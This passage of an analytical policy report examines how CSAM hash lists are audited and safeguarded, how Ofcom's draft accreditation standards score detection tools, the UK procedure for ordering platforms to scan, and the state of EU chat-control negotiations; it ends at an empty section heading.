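They confirmed 99.99% of the items and raised 59 exceptions:

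- 50 did not meet the legal definition.
- 5 were cartoons or anime that showed the sexual exploitation of a child but fell outside the definition.
- 2 were damaged videos that would not play.
- 2 showed sexual content in which the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult.

Only 50 items, about one in 10,800, failed the definition, and NCMEC reported removing all 59 exceptions in less than five business days. Concentrix reviewed the whole list rather than a sample, so the result has no sampling error.

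The result depends on how carefully the moderators looked. They completed almost 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40% to 65% of their time on them. Assuming eight-hour days, that comes to about four to six seconds per review, although 60% of the items were videos. A few seconds are enough to recognize a holiday photograph or a political poster, but perhaps not to judge whether someone is 17 or 19. Concentrix did not publish how often its two reviewers disagreed, which would have helped show how many verdicts were difficult.

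NCMEC chose and contracted the auditor, Concentrix, trained its staff and, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, supplied the review system and protocols. Concentrix states that NCMEC did not intervene after the work began. Some dependence is unavoidable, because an auditor needs to see the images and the law allows this in few places, but a regulator could choose the next auditor.

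The audit covered one list at one time. NCMEC has shared more than nine million hashes, though one picture can have several and some may come from other organisations. If the audit's error rate applied to all of them, about 830 would be wrong. A wrong entry produces matches only if people share the picture, so an entry for a popular lawful picture could affect thousands of people.

Concentrix looked for pictures that should not have been on the list. It had no reason to look for pictures that were wrongly missing, though someone protecting offenders would try to keep pictures off the list. An auditor can check for missing pictures by keeping a separate set of confirmed ones and testing whether each new version of the list still contains them. The auditor should also recompute the hashes from the stored files, because a picture can be correct while its hash is wrong.

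### Other safeguards for a list

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it doesn't solve | What an assessor should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reviewers | One person's error or dishonesty | Wrong instructions that all reviewers follow | The disagreement rate, and who can overrule a reviewer |
| Agreement between bodies | A body that is careless or under pressure | Bodies that copy entries from one another | The share of entries that two bodies reviewed separately |
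| Records of origin | Entries that nobody can trace or explain | An insider who falsifies the record | The full record for entries that the assessor picks |
| Sampling audits | Widespread carelessness | A few planted entries | The sample size, the errors found and the auditor's contract |
| Signed updates | Changes made between the keeper and the platform | Wrong entries that the keeper has signed | Proof that platforms reject an update without a valid signature |
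| A route to removal | Known errors that stay on the list | Errors that nobody notices | The time from a complaint until every service has deleted the entry |

A signed update carries a code that only the list's keeper can produce and that any platform can check. If someone changes even one entry in transit, the check fails.

Sampling is good at estimating ordinary errors but poor at finding sabotage. If someone plants ten entries in a list of three million, an auditor who checks 3,000 entries at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Records of origin are more useful, because the auditor can concentrate on entries that came from a single source, that only one person approved, or that produce a sudden burst of matches. Ofcom's sample questions for developers mention requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and the same rule should apply to adding and deleting entries.

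A full audit is less expensive than it sounds. At Concentrix's pace, about 48 moderators could review a list of 2.9 million pictures twice in eight weeks. The distress of looking at the material is a greater concern than the expense, and an authority should consider it before demanding such an audit every year.

Training data for classifiers needs similar records but often lacks them. Ofcom accepts that a developer may not have access to the data used to train and test its own product, because police or a charity may hold it. An assessor then has to question whoever holds the data. Detectors that keep learning from their users, such as KIVI, need extra care. Running every version on the same protected test set would reveal a sudden change, whether from sabotage or bad feedback.

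### Whether anyone has poisoned a list

No public source confirms that anyone has deliberately poisoned a CSAM hash list. The 59 exceptions in the American audit look like errors and borderline cases, and Concentrix did not suggest otherwise.

This offers limited reassurance, because outsiders can hardly examine the lists and none was audited until 2023. A planted lawful picture would still be fairly easy to catch on services where people review matches, since the reviewer would see that it was lawful. A deleted entry would produce no match and therefore no complaint, so this sabotage could last much longer.

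### The fear of political content

The signatories of the 2026 letter fear that less democratic governments would use scanning to find memes that criticize them. The matching software would need no changes, because it finds whatever pictures are on its list. The Canadian Centre replies that critics predicted the same abuse when platforms began matching pictures on their servers about 15 years earlier, and asks where the allegations are.

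The long record is some evidence, but it comes mostly from American companies that scan voluntarily, use lists kept by charities and employ their own reviewers. If a government slipped a protest poster onto such a list, a moderator at any of these companies could reveal it. Review by people outside the government is probably the best protection against secret additions, and it is lost when software blocks uploads automatically or sends matches straight to the police. The British border scan also lacks it.

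The other strong safeguard is to require organisations in different countries to agree on each entry. The system that Apple planned and then abandoned would have used only hashes supplied by at least two child protection organisations working under different governments. Apple would also have published a fingerprint of the whole list so that users could check that they all had the same one. A single government could then neither add a picture alone nor give its own citizens a special version. This safeguard lowers recall, because a newly discovered victim's pictures may be on only one country's list for some time. It also fails if the second organisation imports the first one's entries without checking them.

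Neither safeguard helps against a government that openly orders companies to use its own list. The dispute here is over whether the order would create a new power. Such a government could already demand this of services that scan their servers, and a European law would add little beyond a bad example. The provider of an end-to-end encrypted service can truthfully answer that it has nothing to search, but it could no longer say so if users' devices did the scanning. The Canadian Centre compares such scanning to a smoke alarm, since it checks only files that someone is sending, but the comparison fails if a government can change what the scanner detects.

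Even in a democracy, it is harder to keep political speech off a list of terrorist content than off a list of child abuse images. An auditor can recognise a protest poster among child abuse images in seconds, but a banned group's poster may look much like a dissident's, and reviewers often disagree about hard cases, as the Dutch researchers did. Ofcom's power to require a particular database could steer services towards a well-audited list, but it also lets a public authority choose what they search for. The Online Safety Act limits that choice to terrorism and CSEA content, and only Parliament can widen it. The keeper of a list could make any widening visible by publishing each category's legal definition and number of entries, which would reveal nothing useful to offenders.

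## Accrediting a detector: the UK minimum standards

Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit a detector before Ofcom can order a platform to use it. The government stressed the need for such safeguards while the Online Safety Act was going through Parliament, and Ofcom says accreditation is meant to reduce the risk that software wrongly identifies legal content as illegal. Yet Ofcom's draft standards set no minimum accuracy. Assessors grade the evidence a developer submits, and the product passes if enough of it is good.

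### From the consultation to the published standards

Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) ran from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025. It covered the standards and Ofcom's guidance on how it would use its power to issue notices. Ofcom proposed to audit every product's documents and test results, and asked whether it should also run its own tests on products that passed.

Ofcom took 14 months to turn the answers into advice. On 8 May 2026, it advised the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology to adopt the audit alone, and attached draft standards. The Act leaves the decision to the minister, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026. The grades, pass marks and weights explained here come from Ofcom's draft, so anyone relying on them should check them against the September text.

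Developers apply voluntarily. In the sample application form that Ofcom published with its advice, a developer describes the offences its product detects, the languages it handles, and whether moderators must check all, some or none of its flags. A senior person at the company signs the form. Ofcom then sends the developer a list of questions. It can refuse to consider a product if a court or the data protection regulator has found that the developer broke the law in making it.

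### What the developer has to show

Ofcom's draft contains 16 objectives under four principles.

Under *technical performance*, the developer reports its test results and describes its test data. It also shows that the detector gives consistent results on different systems and compares the detector's classifications with those of human experts.

Ofcom defines *fairness* as the ability to avoid unfair bias across groups of people. A developer has to look for such bias, for example by checking whether a classifier makes more mistakes about one ethnic group. It also has to document how it prepared its data and explain how the detector reaches a decision, in enough detail for Ofcom and the platforms to understand the explanation.

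*Robustness* covers secure development, steady performance over time, recovery from failures and reliable operation on different services and devices. The last of its five objectives concerns threats, including people who alter files to evade the detector.

*Maintainability* is about what happens after the developer has built the product: how it handles updates, quality checks, stored data and customers' complaints.

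An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or appears misleading or inaccurate.

### How the marks add up

The score for an objective is the sum of the grades divided by the highest possible sum, expressed out of 100. With n questions, that is

score = 100 × (sum of grades) / 5n

Ofcom set a pass mark of 80 for the objective on performance metrics and 40 for each of the other 15 objectives. The developer also needs 60 for each principle, calculated in the same way from all the questions under it. The overall score, which must reach 60 as well, is

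0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M

where T, F, R and M are the scores for technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

Suppose a developer answers five questions about performance metrics. Four 5s and a 1 make 21 points out of 25, a score of 84, and the developer passes that objective. Three 5s and two 1s make 17 points, a score of 68, and the developer fails it. The second weak answer lowers the score this much because a 1 is worth only a fifth of a 5. A developer who earned a 1 for every answer would score 20 on every objective and fail them all.

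Ofcom will set the real questions when the scheme opens, but it has published 63 illustrative ones. The table is based on these and shows how many answers need top grades if every other answer gets a 1.

| Principle | Objectives | Sample questions | Weight in overall score | Fewest 5s needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 4 | 15 | 30% | 8 |
| Fairness | 3 | 10 | 30% | 5 |
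| Robustness | 5 | 20 | 30% | 10 |
| Maintainability | 4 | 18 | 10% | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 63 | 100% | 32 |

A developer could therefore gain accreditation with notable limitations in 31 of its 63 answers, provided the good answers are distributed in the right way.

The weights don't affect which products pass. A product that scores at least 60 on each of the four principles has a weighted average of at least 60 whatever the weights, so it can't fail on the overall score alone. The weights would matter only if Ofcom lowered the pass mark for individual principles or used the overall score to compare products.

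### The five questions on performance

The objective on performance metrics is the only one with a mark of 80. Its five sample questions cover the detector's overall results, difficult cases, studies over a long period, the effect of varying the input (such as using low-resolution images), and the confidence scores the software attaches to its verdicts.

At least four of the five answers must earn a 5. A 5 on the first question requires independently verified results from large and representative tests, with errors broken down by content type and language. A developer that reports internal results from limited or uniform test data earns only a 1. A 5 on the question about difficult cases requires independent evaluations that confirm lower error rates.

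A developer can fall short on only one question, so it has to get full marks on at least one of these two. If Ofcom keeps these questions, some independent checking is therefore necessary. The questions don't specify who counts as independent, and a consultant the developer hired might well qualify.

New products are at a disadvantage on the question about long studies. Studies of less than six months earn a 1, and Ofcom prefers evidence covering more than a year. A developer whose detector is four months old can therefore get only a 1 on this question, and needs a 5 on each of the others because only one weak answer is allowed. Cyacomb had worried that newcomers might fail because they couldn't prove that their products worked at scale. Ofcom responded by rewording some objectives so that developers can rely on tests where they have no record of use, which helps with scale but not with the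 length of studies.

Four 5s and a 0 also score exactly 80, and the 0 could be for the first question, which asks for the false positive rate. Ofcom calls that rate mandatory, so an assessor would probably refuse accreditation, but the scoring rules do not make a 0 there an automatic failure. A developer that submits misleading evidence gets the same grade as one that submits none, and can still pass if its other answers are perfect. It would be simple to add a rule that misleading evidence ends the application.

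### Weak evidence on attacks

A detector can pass even if its developer has shown almost nothing about evasion. Three of Ofcom's sample questions deal with threats. In one, Ofcom asks how the developer reduces the risk of people getting around the product and how it has tested for false positives and false negatives. In another, it asks how the developer adapts to new kinds of alteration. In the third, it asks for evidence from simulations of how the detector handles advanced attacks.

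These three answers can earn 15 points, and the pass mark of 40 is equivalent to 6 points. A developer can therefore pass with scores of 5, 1 and 0, if it describes its precautions thoroughly, gives a thin account of how it adapts to new alterations, and submits no simulated attacks.

The low score on this objective has little effect on the robustness score. Robustness has 20 questions worth up to 100 points in total. With 6 points for threats and full marks on the other 17 questions, the detector would score 91. A mediocre record would be enough to reach 60, which takes 54 of the remaining 85 points, for example ten 5s and four 1s. The question on simulated attacks is worth 5 of the 100 points for robustness and 1.5 of 100 overall, while seven of the 20 questions cover secure development, on which any competent software company has documents.

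Good results on unaltered files don't show how well a detector works on altered ones. A platform or a court that sees a robustness score of 91 could easily conclude that someone has tried hard to defeat the detector. Ofcom writes the questions itself, so it can ask more about simulated attacks without going back to the minister, but setting a minimum grade for any one question would mean changing the standards.

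### No maximum false positive rate

In its draft, Ofcom requires developers to measure the false positive rate but doesn't set a maximum for it or a minimum for recall. The results must show that the product can detect illegal content, and the developer must have used them to decide that the product suits the setting it was designed for.

A detector that wrongly flags one in 20 lawful pictures could score 100 for performance metrics if its developer proved that rate with millions of test images, independent verification and a breakdown by language. Another that wrongly flags only one in 100,000 could score 68 and fail because its developer earned only 1s for its account of difficult cases and its study of long-term performance. An assessor might object that no platform could sensibly use the first detector, but the draft contains no figure to support the objection. The developer could also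 reply that the product is for police searches of seized hard disks, where such a rate may be tolerable.

Ofcom wanted principles general enough to fit a wide range of technologies, and it intends to look at a product's false positive rate again before ordering a service to use it. The case for general principles has some merit, because any single limit on false positives low enough to constrain hash matching would exclude every classifier that looks for grooming.

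Separate limits would avoid that problem. Ofcom already plans to sort products into categories as it assesses them, so it could set one limit for matching known images and others for new images and for text. The real obstacle is that each developer chooses its own test data. Under a limit of one in 10,000, a product tested on landscapes would pass when it might have failed on family photographs. A limit would be fair only if the assessor tested every product in a category on the same files, and Ofcom decided against such independent testing.

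### When the developer never saw the data

Ofcom lets developers leave out some evidence if they never had access to the data behind their product. The exception covers three objectives: comparing the detector's output with human judgement, finding and reducing bias, and processing data.

A developer must first try other routes, such as asking the data's owner for a summary. If it still has no evidence, it must satisfy Ofcom that it had no access to the data and explain how it checked that no evidence was available. Ofcom then leaves the question or the whole objective out of the calculation, so the missing evidence doesn't lower the score.

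This can weaken the fairness principle. If Ofcom dropped the objectives on bias and data processing entirely, only the three questions about explaining the detector's decisions would remain. Two 5s and a 0 would give the product 67 for fairness, and that score wouldn't reflect whether it treats people of different ages or skin colours alike. This is the extreme case, since Ofcom marked only three of its seven sample questions on bias and data processing as likely to cause difficulty. Dropping those three would leave seven questions in the principle.

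Ofcom should rarely need to drop the bias objective. A developer who never saw the training images can still run the finished classifier on lawful photographs of teenagers and young adults from different ethnic groups and count the false positives in each group. Not having seen the training data is a reason to test more carefully. The exception doesn't cover the objective on performance metrics, so every applicant must supply some test results.

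### Why Ofcom chose audits alone

Ofcom said it left out independent tests partly because of the cost to itself and to developers. It also feared that the extra expense and complexity would deter applicants.

A consultancy called PUBLIC had estimated the costs in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), using 24 interviews and seven survey responses.

| | Audit alone | Audit and independent tests |
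|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year in which accreditation runs | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Adding testing to the audit would make the first year about five times as expensive. If accreditation then ran every year for four years, the audit alone would cost £0.8 million to £4.3 million over the five years, and the audit with testing £2.6 million to £13.7 million. The ranges are wide because the cost depends heavily on who runs the scheme and how. The number of applicants, which PUBLIC put at 40 to 80 in each period, affects little except staffing.

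The money would go mainly on a secure place to run the tests, computing, and the test files. PUBLIC described three ways of running the tests: a third party does the work, developers connect to the test system remotely, or Ofcom runs everything in a closed environment. The law greatly narrows the choice for CSAM, because only a few organisations may handle the material. Ofcom could legally use cloud computing if the safeguards were exceptionally strong, but PUBLIC's interviewees preferred machines on the assessor's own premises, and some wanted them in Britain.

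These are real difficulties, but the cost is modest for a scheme that could support an order to scan millions of people's messages. Even at the top of the range, testing adds £7.5 million to the first year, about four times what the Home Office spent on three police tools in 2019.

Ofcom's worry that developers might not apply is more persuasive. If the safeguard is so demanding that none do, Ofcom has no accredited product to require and cannot use its power. PUBLIC also warned that testing might discourage developers from taking part, although it would make the scheme more robust by checking how products actually perform.

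Developers told PUBLIC they would take part if accreditation brought commercial benefits, such as credibility and an advantage in winning contracts. The Internet Watch Foundation and the NSPCC, a British children's charity, suggested making accreditation a recognised quality mark, which the foundation compared to the BSI Kitemark on safety products. Ofcom refused because it does not want accreditation to count as its endorsement of a product. Ofcom is right that a mark based on an audit of documents would mislead buyers. But it dropped the tests partly to attract developers, and it can't responsibly offer them a quality mark without testing their products.

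Some respondents wanted every developer to test on the same named datasets. Ofcom objected that it couldn't easily tell whether a developer had run the tests honestly. That is a good reason not to prescribe datasets for an audit, and an even better reason for the assessor, rather than the developer, to run the software.

Testing only for false positives could have avoided much of the expense, because it needs no illegal files. The assessor would still depend on the developer's evidence for recall, and would have to require the same version and threshold for both figures. Otherwise, a developer could submit a strict setting for the false positive test and report recall from a loose one.

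One respondent pointed Ofcom to a precedent for testing on this scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs developers' face recognition software on its own collections of photographs and returns results quickly. Face photographs are much easier to hold than CSAM, so the precedent is stronger for a test of false positives than for a full test.

Ofcom could still have a product tested before ordering a particular service to use it, but it has promised only to consider whether independent tests on that service are appropriate. Testing only the products it is about to require would be cheaper than testing every applicant, and the results would apply to real uploads.

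### What police, platforms and campaigners asked for

The National Crime Agency wanted test sets to have a stated proportion of lawful and illegal files, and to include real images, fully and partly synthetic ones, and images whose status is unclear. It also thought that testing every product on the same real CSAM would help people trust the results. Ofcom agreed that the mix matters but rejected a fixed proportion, and the rest of the proposal lapsed when independent testing was dropped. The agency's point about trust still holds, because two matching tools whose developers report false positive rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 can't be ranked if they were tested on different pictures.

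The agency also found the objective on secure development vague and suggested that government standards might exist. Ofcom looked but found none that suited its purpose, so it cited two international security standards, ISO 27001 and 27032, in the sample questions, where it can change them as practice develops. When the agency asked it to align with regulators abroad, Ofcom replied that it knew of no other regulator that had tried to accredit detectors of this kind.

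Google, which makes many of its own detectors, wanted applicants to choose which measures they submit. Ofcom made the false positive rate compulsory and left applicants fairly free to choose the others. Google also said it would be hard to produce figures for British users alone, and Ofcom accepted results from other countries. Google proposed reusing the figures on automated moderation that platforms already publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom agreed they might be useful evidence, but assessors will have to check what each company counts as an error.

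Cyacomb challenged the meaning of "technology" in the Act, arguing that in ordinary use hash matching is a technology and a company's software is a product that packages it. On that reading, Ofcom might be able to accredit hash matching once, for everyone. Ofcom answered that the Act uses the words "kind of" where Parliament wanted it to deal with a general kind of technology, as in the Codes of Practice, and that section 121 does not use them. It added that accrediting a whole method would defeat the purpose of checking that developers had made their tools accurate.

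Ofcom's reading makes more sense. Two products can use the same perceptual hash with different thresholds and have very different error rates, so accrediting the method would give little information about either product. The drawback is that each small company has to go through the audit separately, which several respondents thought would be a heavy burden.

X and the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objected to accrediting certain products at all. X argued that nobody can scan for specific content on an end-to-end encrypted service without compromising the encryption. X also wanted assessors to check for conflicts with privacy laws during the audit, so that developers could fix problems early. Open Rights Group asked Ofcom to assess the wider risks of scanning technology to the security of personal messages, including those that protect British industry and intelligence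 work. It and other respondents also warned that attackers might be able to reconstruct an image from its hash.

Ofcom declined to exclude any type of technology because the Act sets no such limits. It explained that it accredits products in the abstract and will weigh privacy, free expression and encryption when it considers an order to a particular service. This is a fair answer for encryption, since the same matching software may be harmless on a public image board and dangerous in a private messenger. It is less convincing for the risk that someone could reconstruct an image from its hash. That risk depends mostly on the hash function, which is the same on every service, so accreditation is the natural stage to assess it. An assessor could reasonably do so under the draft's objective on protecting sensitive data during development.

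Several organisations wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment. The Internet Society cited a framework by REPHRAIN, a British research centre, which evaluated tools for finding CSAM in encrypted messages with government funding. Ofcom replied that its principles closely match REPHRAIN's, apart from the human rights assessment, which it would leave until it knew which service was involved. REPHRAIN could assess rights early because its tools were all meant for one setting. Developers who apply to Ofcom also have to state the setting they designed their product for, so an assessor could examine the effects on users there, at least provisionally.

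### Who will do the assessing

In May 2026 Ofcom had not decided whether to run the audits itself or appoint someone else. Ukie, the trade body for the British games industry, wanted any outside assessor to be chosen transparently, with a say for the companies affected. The National Crime Agency asked for checks on conflicts of interest, and for consistent grading if Ofcom appointed more than one body. Consistency will be hard to achieve because the difference between a 1 and a 5 depends on words such as "limited" and "comprehensive". A single disagreement on a performance question can move a product's score from 84 to 68. Ofcom could have two assessors grade each application separately and publish how often they differ, as testers should do with labels.

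PUBLIC had listed other choices in 2025, including whether rejected developers could appeal and whether software that estimates the age of people in sexual images would be eligible. It expected setting up the scheme to take six to 14 months and each accreditation four to nine months. By those estimates, if Ofcom started when the government published the standards, the first accredited product would appear between July 2027 and August 2028.

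## Deciding whether a platform may be ordered to use a detector

An accredited detector will have passed an audit, but whether a particular platform should have to run it is a separate decision, because the same software can work well on one service and badly on another. Suppose a detector finds 90% of illegal pictures and wrongly flags one lawful picture in 100,000. On an image host that receives a million uploads a day, 1,000 of them illegal, it flags 900 illegal pictures and about ten lawful ones, so 99% of its flags are right. On a family photo app that receives 100 million uploads a day, 100 of them illegal, it flags 90 illegal pictures and 1,000 lawful ones, so only 8% of its flags are right.

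The app's family photographs may also raise the false positive rate above the one the developer reported to Ofcom. An order that would obviously help on the image host could do little good on the app and harm many innocent families. British law addresses this by requiring Ofcom to assess each service separately. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would leave the decision to a court or an independent authority.

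### The procedure under section 121

Ofcom may serve a Technology Notice only if it considers the notice necessary and proportionate. According to Ofcom's summary of the Act, a notice can go to any user-to-user service, such as a social network or messenger, or any search engine, provided the Act regulates it and it has links with the United Kingdom. A foreign service has such links, for instance, if it has a significant number of UK users. A notice can require changes only to how the service works in the UK or for its UK users.

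Ofcom first appoints an expert, called a "skilled person", to report on whether to give a notice and what it might require. It then sends the provider a warning notice and considers the reply. It must weigh the matters listed in section 124 of the Act, including the expert's report. If it still decides to go ahead, it serves the notice, and it must review the provider's compliance before the notice expires.

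Ofcom can serve two kinds of notice.

| | Use accredited technology | Develop or source technology |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Terrorism and CSEA | CSEA only |
| Private messages | For CSEA only | Yes |
| Provider's duty | Run the technology and swiftly take down what it finds, or keep people from encountering it | Make its best efforts to obtain technology that meets the minimum standards |
| Time limit | Up to 36 months after the deadline for compliance | A reasonable deadline for each step |
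| Must Ofcom weigh free expression, privacy law, journalism and less intrusive measures under section 124? | Yes | No |

The last row is surprising, because a provider may need new technology where scanning is most intrusive, such as on an encrypted messenger. The probable explanation is that developing software doesn't involve scanning anybody. Ofcom is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, including the rights to privacy and free expression, whichever notice it serves. But a company that has spent two years building a scanner on Ofcom's orders will find it hard to argue later that it can't use it, so Ofcom should weigh all four matters at the start.

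Ofcom has probably never served either kind of notice, since both depend on accuracy standards that the government published only in September. Ofcom also can't require a provider to use accredited technology until a product has been accredited. It could already order a provider to develop technology, but it would first have to commission the expert's report and hear from the provider, and the three months since September are very little time for that.

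### Evidence of harm on the service

Under section 124, Ofcom must consider the kind of service, what users can do there and who they are. It must also consider how common the illegal content is on the service, how widely it spreads, and how likely and severe the harm is. A provider that already scans can supply some of these figures, as LinkedIn did when it found one illegal item among 24 million. But an order is more likely to go to a provider that has never scanned and so can't supply them.

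Ofcom would then have to rely on police cases, users' complaints and hotline findings. These can show that abuse material is on the service but not how much. Comparing services by the number of reports they send to the police would be misleading, because a company that searches thoroughly would seem more dangerous than one that doesn't search at all.

The skilled person could get better evidence by running a detector over a random sample of public uploads, but the sample has to be large. If one upload in a million is illegal, a sample of 100,000 will most likely contain none, and by the rule of three that result shows only that prevalence is below one in 33,000. Nobody can take such a sample from end-to-end encrypted messages, so the evidence about an encrypted service will always be indirect. That is a reason to ask for more evidence, from more than one source, before ordering the service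 to use a detector.

### Less intrusive measures

Before ordering a platform to use accredited technology, Ofcom must consider whether a less intrusive measure would be likely to significantly reduce the illegal content, even if that measure would be less effective than the detector.

Most of the alternatives to a notice are in Ofcom's Codes of Practice. The Codes recommend hash matching for public posts, blocking links to known abuse sites, staffing moderation teams properly, and giving children default settings that make it harder for strangers to find and contact them. The default settings could prevent some grooming without anyone reading a message. They would not stop two adults exchanging abuse pictures in private, and the Codes can't recommend scanning private messages for them, so the case for a notice is strongest there.

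The case for a notice is weaker for terrorist content. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed adding hash matching for this content to the Codes. Both the Codes and a terrorism notice can cover only public content, so a provider that followed the new measure would already be doing much of what a notice could require. If a provider already runs accredited technology, Ofcom can order it to use that technology more effectively, for example by updating its hash list more often. This is less intrusive than requiring a second detector.

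### Testing the detector on the service

Ofcom issued its final guidance on these notices on 8 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released guidance on technology notices*. In it, Ofcom commits to considering whether the provider can technically do what the notice would require, although the Act doesn't oblige it to consider this.

The commitment matters because a notice to use accredited technology automatically requires the provider to make any changes to the service's design or operation that the technology needs to work effectively. These changes must be proportionate, according to the Act's explanatory notes. A small image host might install a matching tool in a week, but a messenger that can't read its users' messages could have to rebuild its product to comply with the same order.

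Ofcom has not promised to test a detector on the service that would have to use it. It should, because accreditation may rest on results from other settings. A matching tool that performed well on photographs may be slow on long videos, and a text classifier tested in English may fail on a forum whose members write in Somali. A trial on the service's own public uploads would reveal such problems if it used the accredited version at the threshold the notice would prescribe.

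### False alarms and people to check them

The Act allows a provider to comply with a notice by using the technology alone or together with human moderators. For the family photo app, this choice matters more than the detector's recall. Checking its 1,090 flags a day at one minute each would take about 18 hours, so three people could do it. If the app removed flagged pictures automatically, it would remove 1,000 lawful family photographs a day. If it reported them unchecked, the National Crime Agency would have to check them.

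A detector with ten times the false alarm rate, one in 10,000, would send the moderators about 10,090 flags, enough to occupy 21 people working full shifts. Many companies could afford that, but a forum run by three volunteers could not handle even a far smaller queue.

The matters listed in section 124 do not include false alarms or police capacity, though Ofcom can take wrong removals into account as interference with free expression. It would do well to say in every decision how many lawful items the detector will flag each day at the stated threshold, who will check them, and how many reports will reach the police. If a developer has told Ofcom that moderators must check the detector's flags, Ofcom shouldn't order a provider to use it unless the provider has the moderators to do so.

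### Public posts, private messages and encryption

A notice about terrorist content can cover only content that users communicate publicly. In doubtful cases Ofcom has to consider how many people in Britain can see the content, what restricts access to it and how easily others can forward it. A channel with 50,000 subscribers that anyone may join would probably count as public, but a family's group chat would not.

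The different treatment makes sense mainly because the two kinds of content do harm in different ways. Propaganda needs an audience, so removing it from public places prevents most of the damage. But each private exchange of a picture of a child's abuse violates the child again. Offenders also mostly approach children in private messages, which a notice limited to public posts would miss.

This reasoning fits known abuse pictures well but grooming much less well, because identifying grooming depends on context as much as identifying terrorist content does. Parliament nevertheless put grooming in the same category as abuse pictures, and Ofcom can correct for this only by requiring stronger evidence before it orders a platform to scan conversations.

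The British Act does not exempt encrypted services. Under section 124, Ofcom must weigh the risk that the detector will break privacy law, which is a narrower question than how much privacy people will lose. Ofcom's human rights duty covers the wider question, because any interference with privacy must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it. On an encrypted service, the interference would affect every user, including those whose messages the detector never flags, because the scanner would have to run on their phones or the provider would have to weaken the encryption. A low false positive rate would not reduce that interference.

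Ofcom must consider whether the detector could make journalism harder to find on a user-to-user service or expose confidential sources. The deletion of Higgins's research videos is an example of the first harm.

### The platform's right to be heard

The warning notice has to explain what Ofcom intends to require and invite the provider to respond. Providers know things outside experts don't, such as which file types their users send and what happened when they last tried a similar tool. They also have an interest in exaggerating the difficulty, so Ofcom should ask them for test results and staffing figures rather than opinions. Ofcom should also give the provider the skilled person's report, with any details that would help offenders removed, so that it can respond to the evidence.

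Unlike the provider, the users whose messages the detector would scan are not invited to comment on the warning, though Ofcom can require the provider to let them challenge a removal afterwards. Ofcom could ask privacy groups and children's charities to comment on a public version of the warning. This would take a few weeks, but Ofcom would hear from people who have no commercial stake in the decision.

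### The EU proposal's single reliability test

In Britain, Ofcom can serve a notice without a judge's approval. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, a national authority would apply for a detection order, and a court or an independent administrative authority would decide whether to issue it.

The planned EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse would support these authorities. Its tasks include processing companies' reports, maintaining databases of indicators (the hashes and other data that detectors look for) and sharing information with Europol and national police, according to CADE Project's *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules*. In the Commission's version, it would also give an opinion on each planned order and offer companies detection software free of charge. The Centre could then advise a court to order the use of software it supplies, which searches for entries it has chosen,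 so a judge would need independent advice about the error rate.

The proposal covers known material, new material and solicitation, the legal term for grooming. It sets different conditions for each, and orders to detect solicitation have a shorter time limit than orders to detect known material. Wilde points out that these differences reflect how intrusive each search is, and that the accuracy requirement is the same for all three. Detection technology must be "sufficiently reliable", meaning that it keeps errors to the minimum possible.

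A detector can pass this test if it is as good as it can be, even if it is not good enough. A matching tool with one false match in a billion files would pass, but so could a grooming classifier with one false alarm in 100 conversations, if nobody had built a better one. On a service with ten million innocent conversations a day, that classifier would produce 100,000 false alarms. The judge could still refuse the order as disproportionate, but the test meant to deal with accuracy would not help with that decision.

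### Parliament's targeted orders and the Council's voluntary scanning

The Commission wanted the power to make services search all their users' content. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that neither of the bodies that must approve the law wants this. Parliament would aim the orders at suspects, and the Council would allow only voluntary scanning.

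Parliament's negotiators insist that searches target individual users, have a judge's approval and look only for known material. In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, says that any text permitting mass surveillance is unlawful and would fail in court. The Council's own lawyers largely agree. They consider suspicionless scanning of communications unlawful and objected to a compromise text this spring because it still involved a general search of people's messages. They saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Their advice deserves some weight because it goes against the Council's wishes.

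Targeting also improves precision. Suppose a classifier finds 94% of illegal pictures and wrongly flags one lawful picture in 1,000. If one picture in a million is illegal, as might be the case across a whole service, 0.09% of its flags are correct. If the classifier is used only on suspects, and one in 100 of their pictures is illegal, 90% of its flags are correct.

The Council objects to targeted orders on practical grounds. Police can already demand a suspect's data from the provider and analyse it themselves, so the governments have "clear doubts" that a targeted order would add much. It would also miss every offender whom nobody suspects yet, and general scanning is meant to find those people. This is the best argument for the Council's position. Parliament's only good answer is that being unable to find unknown offenders does not normally entitle the police or anyone else to search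 everybody's letters.

A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), records other, weaker arguments. Spain's representative said that Spanish campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That supports scanning public posts, which the Council's lawyers accept, more than it supports scanning private chats. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale across the EU, but clear rules of either kind would remove that uncertainty.

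The governments are divided. At least nine want companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming. Several would allow searches only for known and new material, and some only for known material. France and Hungary will not accept searches for grooming. In June, Italy, Poland and Austria were still critical of any scanning by providers.

When scanning is voluntary, the company chooses the detector and the threshold, and no court has to find beforehand that the service needs it. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports from the Council presidency's note on the September talks that some governments might accept safeguards such as written search plans, later review and limiting a search to part of a service. According to the same note, the rules must not hinder or delay scanning. If a company may carry out its search plan before anyone has read it, the plan is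 little more than a record, though a record that included error rates would still be an improvement.

### Where the negotiations stand

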